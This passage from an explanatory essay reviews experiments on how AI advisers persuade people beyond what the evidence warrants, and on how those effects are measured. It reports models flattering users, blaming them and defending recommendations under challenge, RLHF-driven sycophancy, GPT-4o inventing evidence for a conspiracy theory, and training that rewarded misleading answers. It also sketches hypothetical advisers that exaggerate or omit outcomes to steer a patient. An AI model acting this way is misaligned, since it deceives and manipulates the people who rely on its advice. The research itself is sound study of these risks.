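The same research group had already connected claim density with persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. Telling models to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the methods of canvassers who draw out personal experiences, worked less well than simply telling them to be persuasive.

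Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes a separate experiment in which participants had a similar impression. Without knowing who had written the messages, they credited the AI-written ones with logic and clear facts, and the human-written ones with stories and personal experience.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used an AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, to check the models' claims. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

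The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to use invented information did not make it more persuasive. This was a fairly weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But the study also found no sign that inaccurate claims increased persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

The 2026 experiments suggest why making false claims does a persuader so little harm. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants were also as likely to feel they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. As in the vividness experiments, nobody can calculate how far these opinions should have moved, but any movement that came from false claims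 was excess persuasion.

A more favourable reading of these results is that if AI persuades mainly by giving people information, it could leave them better informed than slogans and attack advertisements do. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility and say it depends on how accurate the AI is, what it replaces, and whether people can absorb so many claims. In their 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

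In the 2025 study, the AI made 5.6 checkable claims in an average conversation, of which 16% were inaccurate. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, it made 22.1, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. A person in one of those conversations therefore got about three times as many accurate claims as usual (15.5 instead of 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9). She would know more true things about the subject but also have more false beliefs, and she couldn't tell which ones were false.

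### Explanations and tone

An adviser often gives a verdict and then explains it. Even if the explanation adds no evidence, it may help someone use what she already knows, as a simulation can. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help in this way.

In one study, 320 people saw facts about a student or an adult, such as study time or education, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student had passed a class or whether the adult earned more than a certain amount. Some participants saw only this, while others also read an explanation of the prediction, which GPT-4o had written from the same facts in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

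People who read the neutral explanation followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction, but the explanations did not make answers more accurate. In a further analysis, the explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, so following the AI more often did not help, even though it was fairly accurate.

Persuasive wording did not increase this effect. People took longer to decide after an extremely persuasive explanation than after a neutral one. They also followed the AI less often, although that difference could be due to chance. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants did not find the exaggerated language convincing. A neutral explanation may therefore produce more unwarranted agreement than an exaggerated one, because it gives the reader less reason to be suspicious.

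The form of an explanation can also affect people's confidence separately from their accuracy. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 factual claims were true. Participants could ask for advice, which came in one of eight styles, and then change their answer. One style stated the key fact plainly, another explained it step by step, and a third asked a question that pointed to missing information. For the false claim that Phil Knight created ASICS, the third style mentioned his role at Nike and asked how Nike and ASICS were connected.

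Overall, participants answered 56% of the claims correctly before advice and 72% afterwards. The plain statement and the step-by-step explanation were among the most helpful styles. Confidence rose with all eight styles, including the probing questions, which did not improve accuracy. Participants did not prefer the styles that helped them most. Their favourite style gave extra context that drew attention away from the key point, and its effect on accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance. They ranked the plain statement in the middle.

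One style surrounded the facts with nonsense, such as describing noble gases as generous and high-class, and improved accuracy by about 18 percentage points. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that obviously unreliable advice makes people examine a claim more closely. A simpler explanation is that the advice still contained the correct fact.

The comparison between styles is rough, because each style was paired with a different set of five claims, and some sets may have been easier to correct than others. The researchers also wrote most of the advice by hand and describe the experiment as exploratory. Still, the experiment gives developers a reason not to choose an adviser's style by asking users which one they like.

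### Advice tailored to one person

The 2025 political experiments found little benefit from tailoring. Models given information about the person they were talking to, or trained on such information, were only 0.43 points more persuasive on average. But *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, a review of the wider research, argues that tailoring works. The effect of tailoring may depend on whether the personal details are relevant to the decision.

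The amount, tone and tailoring of information can easily seem to persuade people when the decision is about money. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 American investors to rank three real pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The researchers hid the companies' names and chose companies for which any ranking was defensible. Each participant then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for a different order or, sometimes, the same one. Participants could then change their ranking.

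The researchers assigned the AI's ranking in advance, using all six possible orders equally often, and told it to present that ranking as its own judgement. The AI's preference therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1. The AI could use only the evidence about the companies that participants could already see, and it occasionally reminded them that the decision was theirs.

For half the participants, the AI tied this evidence to their job, age, income, household and values. It might tell someone that she would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Of the participants who received tailored evidence, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and on average they also moved closer to the AI's order. They noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but rated the AI as no more correct, trustworthy or intelligent than the other participants did.

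Personal details can be a good reason to change an investment decision. Someone who needs her savings next year should worry more about a sudden fall in price than someone who will retire in 30 years. But the AI would have connected the same woman's age and income to whichever ranking it had been assigned. This made the argument feel more relevant to her without making that ranking any better for her than the other five.

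Tailoring did not detectably change how likely people said they were to invest in the companies or how confident they were in their ranking. When the AI matched its manner to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts, more people changed their ranking (53.3% compared with 40.8%), but the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. In an exploratory analysis, less experienced investors seemed easier to influence.

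### When users push back

Challenging an adviser is a natural defence against these effects, but it may lead to more persuasion. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. They were part of a group of 244 consultants (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*). The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts from the 72 consultants and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

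When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and analysis. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion but blamed the user, writing that "it seems you did not provide any financial data". The summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review, warns that large amounts of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

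Some of this behaviour is harder to criticise than the phrase "persuasion bombing" suggests. A consultant who asks for a justification should expect one, and a good adviser doesn't abandon a sound recommendation whenever somebody questions it. In a short commentary, Downes doubts that the business problem had a correct answer and says a student might defend an answer against a professor in the same way. Classifying the tactics in a reply also doesn't measure how far the reply changed anyone's mind.

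Downes also objects that the model is out of date. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and many generations of models have replaced it. Later models often have the opposite fault. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that treat a request to reconsider as evidence that their first answer was wrong. Such a model may change a correct answer when a mistaken user questions it.

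If an adviser always stands firm or always backs down when a patient asks whether it is sure, its reply gives her no new evidence. She would learn more by checking one of its claims elsewhere.

### How training rewards answers that seem right

In most of these experiments, researchers had told the AI to persuade. The consultants had not, but the AI did so anyway. One likely cause is how developers train language models after the models have learned to produce text.

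In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. This rewards good answers when the people judging them know the subject and have time to check, but otherwise it rewards answers that seem good. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that judges often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate one that admits uncertainty. Training on those choices can produce an overconfident adviser even if the developer doesn't intend it.

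Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how training enlarges such a bias. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. In a simple case, where every agreeing answer gets the same amount of extra reward over every correcting one, their formula becomes

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × extra reward)

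Here e is about 2.72, and β measures how hard the training pushes the model toward high scores.

Suppose a patient wrongly believes that an operation carries no risk. Before training, the model agrees with such false beliefs in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 0.25. Agreeing earns one extra unit of reward, and β sets how strongly training favors reward. If β is 1, the odds rise to 0.68 and the model agrees 40% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees 65% of the time. The reward is equally biased in both cases, but a higher β increases the effect of that bias. If the model had never agreed with such beliefs before training, this training would not make it agree with them.

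The first part of the derivation applies to any trait that earns extra reward, so a confident tone would become more common in the same way. To remedy sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to stop agreement from increasing. In the example, a penalty of one unit would keep agreement at 20%. To do the same for overconfidence, a developer would first need a reliable way to tell when an answer is more confident than its evidence justifies.

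There is good evidence that people's choices contain this bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. It also mentions that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. If a user becomes more certain only because the AI agrees with them, the added certainty is excess persuasion.

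It is less clear that ordinary training teaches models to defend wrong answers more convincingly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge the results under time pressure. People approved more answers after the models were trained, but the answers were hardly more correct. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41% before training. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

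Later work has undermined this result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, but the original figures are no longer a sound estimate of the size of this effect.

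In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues built a reward model that predicted which reply would change a person's opinion most, and used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The result shows that accuracy can fall when the reward doesn't measure it. The researchers deliberately rewarded persuasion, so ordinary training on approval may have a different effect.

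They also compared two releases of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which they believed to be the same size. Under the same instructions to persuade, the newer release moved people 3.5 points further, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI's later training had evidently changed both persuasiveness and accuracy, but outsiders could not see what it had rewarded.

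## Measuring whether advice persuades beyond its evidence

An AI adviser can change a person's mind by misleading her or by telling her something she needed to know, and the change can be equally large either way. To find excess persuasion, researchers therefore have to compare her new belief or choice with a standard of correctness.

### Two funds, one of them better

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built such a standard into an investment task. Each investor had 100 units of income in each of six periods, and first decided how many units to put into an index fund each time. She then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value. Whatever the index does, her final holding is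 proportional to

(amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee)

If she invests 50 units each time, A gives her 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 and B gives her 44 × 0.97 = 42.7, so A is better in every market. If she invests 100, A gives her 89.2 and B gives her 91.2, so B is better. One provider is therefore strictly better for each investor, but it is hard to see which. Of 300 investors without advice, 63.7% chose the better one.

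Another 1,200 investors could discuss the choice with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which was set to promote a randomly chosen provider. The researchers presented the chatbot neutrally to half of these investors. They told the other half that it came from the investor's bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice. A further 600 investors talked to a participant who would earn £2.50 if the investor chose a particular provider.

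| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points or cut it by 29.3, depending on the draw. Averaged over both cases, 60.8% of its users chose the better fund, slightly fewer than with no advice. Human advisers had less influence in both directions. In a smaller test, professional financial advisers came closer to the chatbot's influence but still had less.

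Many of the investors who chose the worse fund on the neutral chatbot's advice had behaved sensibly. They did not know that the researchers had told it which provider to promote. When the researchers asked the same model only to find the better provider, it did so in 99% of 1,000 tests, so its recommendation would have been excellent evidence without the instruction to promote one.

The result for the bank's chatbot is more worrying because those investors knew that somebody had a stake in their choice, yet followed the advice as readily as the others did. The disclosure was weak, since it omitted the size of the bonus and the name of the provider that would trigger it. With a notice that the bank earns more from Provider A, investors would know which recommendation to discount. But this may not be enough, because Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which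 explicit labels on sponsored products did not significantly reduce a chatbot's influence.

### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, researchers usually measure persuasive force by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose the back-surgery patient expects to be off work for 12 weeks, the adviser says 6, and she changes her estimate to 9. The weight is (9 − 12)/(6 − 12) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it completely. The averages of 32% to 48% that Bailey and colleagues found correspond to weights of 0.32 to 0.48.

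Whether 0.5 is the right weight depends on how accurate she and the adviser are. If their errors are unrelated and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

(her typical error)² / [(her typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²]

If her estimates are typically off by 4 weeks and the adviser's by 2, the best weight on the adviser's estimate is 16/20, or 0.8, and she should have moved to 7.2 weeks. If hers are typically off by 2 weeks and the adviser's by 4, the best weight is 0.2, and she should have moved only to 10.8. Her answer of 9 weeks would mean she was persuaded too little in the first case and too much in the second.

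The measure cannot be calculated when the advice matches the person's first answer, even if the advice makes the person much more confident, and it is of little use for studying yes-or-no decisions.

### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often count how many people end up agreeing with the AI. Some of those people would have given that answer anyway, so *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports how often people switch to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it. A high switching rate is desirable only if the advice was right.

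Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that took this into account. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out how to measure both, using only the cases in which the person and the adviser disagree and one of them is right:

rate of rightly accepting = switches to a correct answer / all cases where only the adviser was right

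rate of rightly rejecting = correct answers kept / all cases where only the person was right

Suppose there are 100 such disagreements. The adviser is right in 60 of them, and people switch in 45 of those, so they accept 75% of the good advice. The adviser is wrong in the other 40, and people keep their own answer in 24 of those, so they reject 60% of the bad advice. Someone who always follows the advice would accept 100% of the good advice and reject 0% of the bad advice.

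*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) combines the two rates by dividing the share of good advice people accept by the share of bad advice they accept. In the example, this is 75/40, or about 1.9. This number is a likelihood ratio, so people are about 1.9 times as likely to switch when the advice is right as when it is wrong. A ratio of 1 would mean that people cannot tell good advice from bad.

The investment experiment allows a rough version of the same calculation. Without advice, 36.3% of investors chose the worse fund. When the neutral chatbot promoted the better fund, it persuaded about 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the worse one. When it promoted the worse fund, it persuaded about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one, giving a ratio of 1.4. These estimates assume that nobody reacted by choosing the opposite of what the chatbot promoted. For the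 human advisers, the shares were 45% and 23%, a ratio of 1.9. Investors may therefore have been better at telling good advice from bad when it came from humans, as well as less likely to follow it, but both ratios are uncertain because each group had about 300 people.

An overall score can hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of decisions in which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But the study found no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. If an adviser is right more often than wrong, almost anything that makes people follow it more will improve the overall score.

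Making people more suspicious can lead them to ignore good advice. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, all three remedies tested in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

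Raees and Papangelis argue that a person who accepts everything a highly accurate system recommends is complying with it rather than relying on it appropriately. That seems too strict. If an adviser is right 95% of the time and a patient cannot tell which advice is wrong, accepting all of it may be the best she can do. Her failure to reject bad advice would then show that she lacks knowledge, not necessarily that the adviser's presentation swayed her.

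### Confidence and accuracy

A person can accept a correct answer and still be far too sure of it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured this by showing 301 Americans three language models' answers to exam and trivia questions. Each participant read 40 answers, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each was right. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see.

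They used two measures. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group, and weight it by the group's share of all answers:

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Suppose a user is 90% confident in 60 answers, of which 42 (70%) are right, and 60% confident in another 40, of which 24 (60%) are right. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 percentage points.

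Discrimination is the probability that a user is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. If she is 90% and 60% confident in two right answers, and 80% and 50% confident in two wrong ones, she ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, for a score of 0.75. Guessing would score 0.5. A user can have no calibration error and still be unable to tell which answers are wrong, for example if she is 70% confident in every answer from a model that is right 70% of the time.

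The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, while participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey. Calibration error was much larger for participants than for the models, and on the exam questions this was mostly because participants were overconfident. But Steyvers and colleagues had chosen questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. People used to easier questions would expect higher accuracy, which may explain some of the overconfidence.

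Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", a difference small enough to be due to chance. The extra confidence therefore looks like excess persuasion.

When the researchers looked only at cases in which those phrases happened to match the model's own probability, both calibration and discrimination were better. However, participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model, and they chose its answer 82% of the time. All three models are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how accurate advisers are today.

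### Learning from an adviser's record

A person who cannot judge an answer may still learn how far to trust the adviser. Jones and colleagues tested this by varying how often their adviser was right. In the first four of five conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers measured how many participants it persuaded in the fifth, when it always disagreed with the participant. In some versions of the experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in others they received no feedback.

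| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Persuaded by adviser that had been always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | One they felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | One they felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | One they had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | One they had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
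| 4 (American adults) | One they felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When people got feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, they were just as likely to follow an adviser after it had been wrong four times as after it had been right four times. The figures in the third experiment were 48% for the bad adviser and 38% for the good one, but a gap of that size could easily be chance, so it does not show that people preferred the bad adviser. These figures leave out the students who saw only a single line of advice.

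The third experiment was the hardest test, because students started out 95% confident in a correct answer and the adviser's final argument was always for the wrong one. The 67% who gave way to the reliable adviser still had good reason to, so their switching does not show excess persuasion. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. A student who knew this should have given her own answer odds of 55 to 45. By the formula used for the entrepreneur's companies, an adviser that has been right four times out of four has a 5 in 6 chance of being right again. If it disagrees with her on a question with two possible answers, her odds fall to a fifth of what they were, or 11 to 45. She then has only about a 20% chance of being right, so she should switch.

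After four wrong answers, the same calculation gives the adviser a 1 in 6 chance of being right, so its disagreement should raise the student's confidence in her own answer to about 86%. Yet 21% of the students in that position switched to its answer, as did 61% of those in the first experiment, who had initially been unsure. The 61% was clearly above the rate Jones and colleagues would expect by chance, but the 21% narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

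In the second experiment, students without feedback estimated that the always-right adviser made fewer errors than the always-wrong one (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not affect whether they followed the advice. A survey that asked only about trust would have overstated how discerning they were.

The fourth experiment added human advisers and replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive than a mixed record did, but barely helped the humans (51% compared with 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that people who had to argue for a correct answer they did not understand often explained it badly, so they did not get credit for being right. The AI was also persuasive from the first conversation, before it had any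 record. People seem to trust AI advisers a lot at first and lose that trust only when they learn of mistakes.

### Whether the truth has an advantage

The truth advantage is the simplest measure of whether persuasion favours accuracy:

truth advantage = success when arguing for true claims − success when arguing for false ones

Jones and colleagues pooled the first and last conversations from all four experiments. When the AI disagreed with people, it persuaded them 81% of the time if its answer was true and 71% if it was false, a truth advantage of 10 percentage points. At these rates, if an adviser argued for true and false answers equally often, only 53% of the people it persuaded (81 of every 152) would have moved to the truth.

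The advantage grew with people's confidence in their first answer. Jones and colleagues estimate it at about 1 point for someone who was 50% confident and 17 points for someone who was 90% confident. People who are unsure are the most likely to ask for advice, so the advantage may be smallest for those who need it most. There was no advantage when people saw only a single line of advice. Discussion apparently gave confident people a chance to find the flaws in a false argument.

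In the fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones, a gap of 32 percentage points. The AI succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a gap of 15 points, although the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. The AI's gap may partly reflect the model's behavior rather than its audience's, because the model abandoned its assigned answer in 8% of conversations when that answer was false, and in only one of 1,467 when it was true.

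Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers and doubters can both cite a lot of apparent evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. A fact-checking program rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

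| AI system | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

In the first two rows, the AI was about equally effective arguing for or against a theory, so the truth had no detectable advantage on average. Very large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against the theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

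Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims created a truth advantage of more than 6 points. The share of its pro-conspiracy claims that were plainly false fell from 23% to 6%. Some of the effect came from conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, but its arguments were also weaker when it continued. GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually argued against the theory whatever the researchers told it. Belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for the theory. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the contrast between them shows that developers can affect whether an adviser promotes falsehoods.

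Even in the quarter of conversations where the AI's claims were most accurate, belief in the conspiracy rose by between 5 and 12 points, depending on the experiment. An AI can mislead by selecting true facts, and checking claims one at a time would not detect this. An adviser could similarly take the back-surgery patient to 86% with ten true facts in favour of her operation.

The size of the truth advantage also depends on what researchers measure. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the AI argued against a theory, the proportion of participants who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI argued for the theory, no model raised that proportion by more than 9 points. People may be more careful about what they say in public than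 about what they believe.

Participants' ratings of the AI were a poor guide to its honesty. In the first two experiments, they thought the AI's arguments were stronger and more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. Across all four experiments, they rated it slightly higher when it argued against the conspiracy, counting only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions.

### The likelihood ratio implied by a change of mind

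The most direct measure of excess persuasion is the one that gave the back-surgery patient a ratio of 7 when her study supported only 2. It compares the evidence with the likelihood ratio that a person's change of belief implies:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after the advice / odds before the advice

Dividing this by the ratio the evidence supports gives 7/2, so the patient responded 3.5 times as strongly as the evidence warranted.

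One participant in the conspiracy experiments thought there was a 49% chance that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o invented evidence for this, the participant put the chance at 99%. The odds rose from about 0.96 to 99, a factor of about 103, although fabricated evidence warrants a factor of about 1. A second conversation that corrected the false claims lowered the participant's estimate to 10%.

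Changes in belief that are equal in percentage points can differ in odds. A move from 49% to 55% implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, while a move from 93% to 99% implies one of about 7.5. An experiment that averages percentage points treats these changes as equal because both are 6 points.

The measure has practical problems, which may be why few experiments on AI advice report it. A person who answers 100% has infinite odds. Many people also use a scale from 0 to 100 to express how strongly they feel rather than a probability. Finally, researchers need to know the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which they usually do only when they have designed the evidence themselves or, like Kovach and colleagues, have recorded how often the adviser was right.

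### Convincing advice that did not change donations

Some experiments find much less influence. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no discussion. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

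People rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice, by 0.91 standard deviations, and the AI as more rational and trustworthy. But they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences were not statistically significant. As with vivid messages, we could not tell from people's ratings of how convincing the advice was whether it changed what they did.

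This result is weaker evidence than it appears that AI advice has no effect. The published statistics are compatible with the AI having cut donations by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice. The AI also had no instructions to persuade anyone. When it suggested a sum, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. In 87% of conversations, it endorsed what the person was already inclined to do, compared with 47% for human advisers. By contrast, the AI in the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues tried to raise money and succeeded.

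The instructions may therefore explain much of the difference. An adviser that mostly agrees with people will not move the average donation far, but it could still make each person more certain of a choice they had hardly considered. Maier and colleagues report another sign of this accommodation. When they asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave away the whole £97 in all 20 trials, so its own choice was a poor guide to its advice.

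Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI and human persuaders differed by only 0.02 standard deviations in persuasiveness. AI was about as persuasive as the people in those studies, but this doesn't show that AI persuasion is weak, because both may have moved their audiences a long way.

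The result is also an average over very different studies, and chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between them. Some used single messages written by GPT-3, and others used whole conversations with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The search for studies ended in May 2025. Since then, AI has outperformed people in the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues and in the contest against elite debaters, so the finding of parity is probably out of date for conversations in which the AI is trying to persuade.

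### Questions without answers, laboratories and delay

Many questions people bring to an adviser have no agreed answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and it applies equally to the political issues that Hackenburg and colleagues used.

Researchers can still learn something by randomly assigning people to hear an AI argue one side or the other. In the first conspiracy experiment, average belief ended at about 69 in one group and 43 in the other. These averages are about 26 points apart, so at least one must be about 13 points or more from the average belief that the full evidence warrants. The same calculation works for opinions on a tax or a war.

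But this does not show which group was wrong, or why. Each group heard different arguments, and its members may have responded sensibly to a one-sided case. To isolate the effect of presentation, researchers have to give both groups the same facts and change only how they appear, as Norris did with the camera angles.

Laboratory results may also not carry over to real advice. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers, so people may have thought less carefully than they would about their own health or money. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices. In many experiments, a random draw decides whether the advice is good, while a real adviser may be right far more often.

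In the investment experiment, if the neutral chatbot had promoted the better fund 95% of the time, about 85% of investors would have chosen correctly, compared with 64% without advice. It would have left investors better off on average as long as it promoted the better fund more than about 55% of the time. The same willingness to follow advice can therefore help or harm people, depending on how often the adviser is right. To judge a real system, researchers would need to know how often it gives bad advice as well as how often people accept it.

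Most of these experiments also measure beliefs and choices within minutes of the conversation. Measuring this early can overstate lasting changes of opinion. In the political experiments, for example, most of the AI's effect disappeared within months. It can also miss effects that build up slowly over many conversations. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) describes longer studies in which people came to seek more companionship from AI while enjoying it less.

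Delayed feedback also affects whether people can correct their trust in an adviser. The students who learned to doubt a bad adviser saw the right answer immediately after each conversation. An investor who follows a chatbot into a fund with slightly higher fees may lose money for 30 years without finding out that a lower-fee fund was better.

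## What makes an influence manipulative

Whether an influence is manipulative depends on how it works and, in most definitions, on what the influencer is trying to do. A researcher can therefore show that an AI adviser raised the back-surgery patient's estimate to 75% when the evidence supported only 46%, without showing that the adviser manipulated her.

Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with two other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives a person reasons she can examine and reject. Coercion leaves her only one acceptable option, as when a robber points a gun at her. But plenty of influence fits neither description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including charm, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement. It is hard to say what these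 tactics have in common, and philosophers have proposed several competing definitions.

Five versions of the patient's consultation help to compare them:

- In the frightening animation, the adviser shows her an accurate depiction of a nerve injury that the operation causes in 2 of every 100 patients. It gives her that figure too, and shows the injury because she does not seem to have taken the risk in.
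- In the missing outcomes, it shows her a patient striding up a hill, which a few people can do after the operation. It leaves out the likelier results, such as walking to the shops with less pain, because they might put her off.
- In the well-meant exaggeration, it tells her that her chance of benefit is 75%, although it has calculated 46%, because it thinks surgery is best for her and that she is too timid.
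- In the closing remark, it tells her truthfully that most spinal surgeons recommend the operation for her condition, in order to stop her asking about physiotherapy.
- The trained persuader has no intentions at all, but its training strengthened whatever wording led patients to accept a recommendation.

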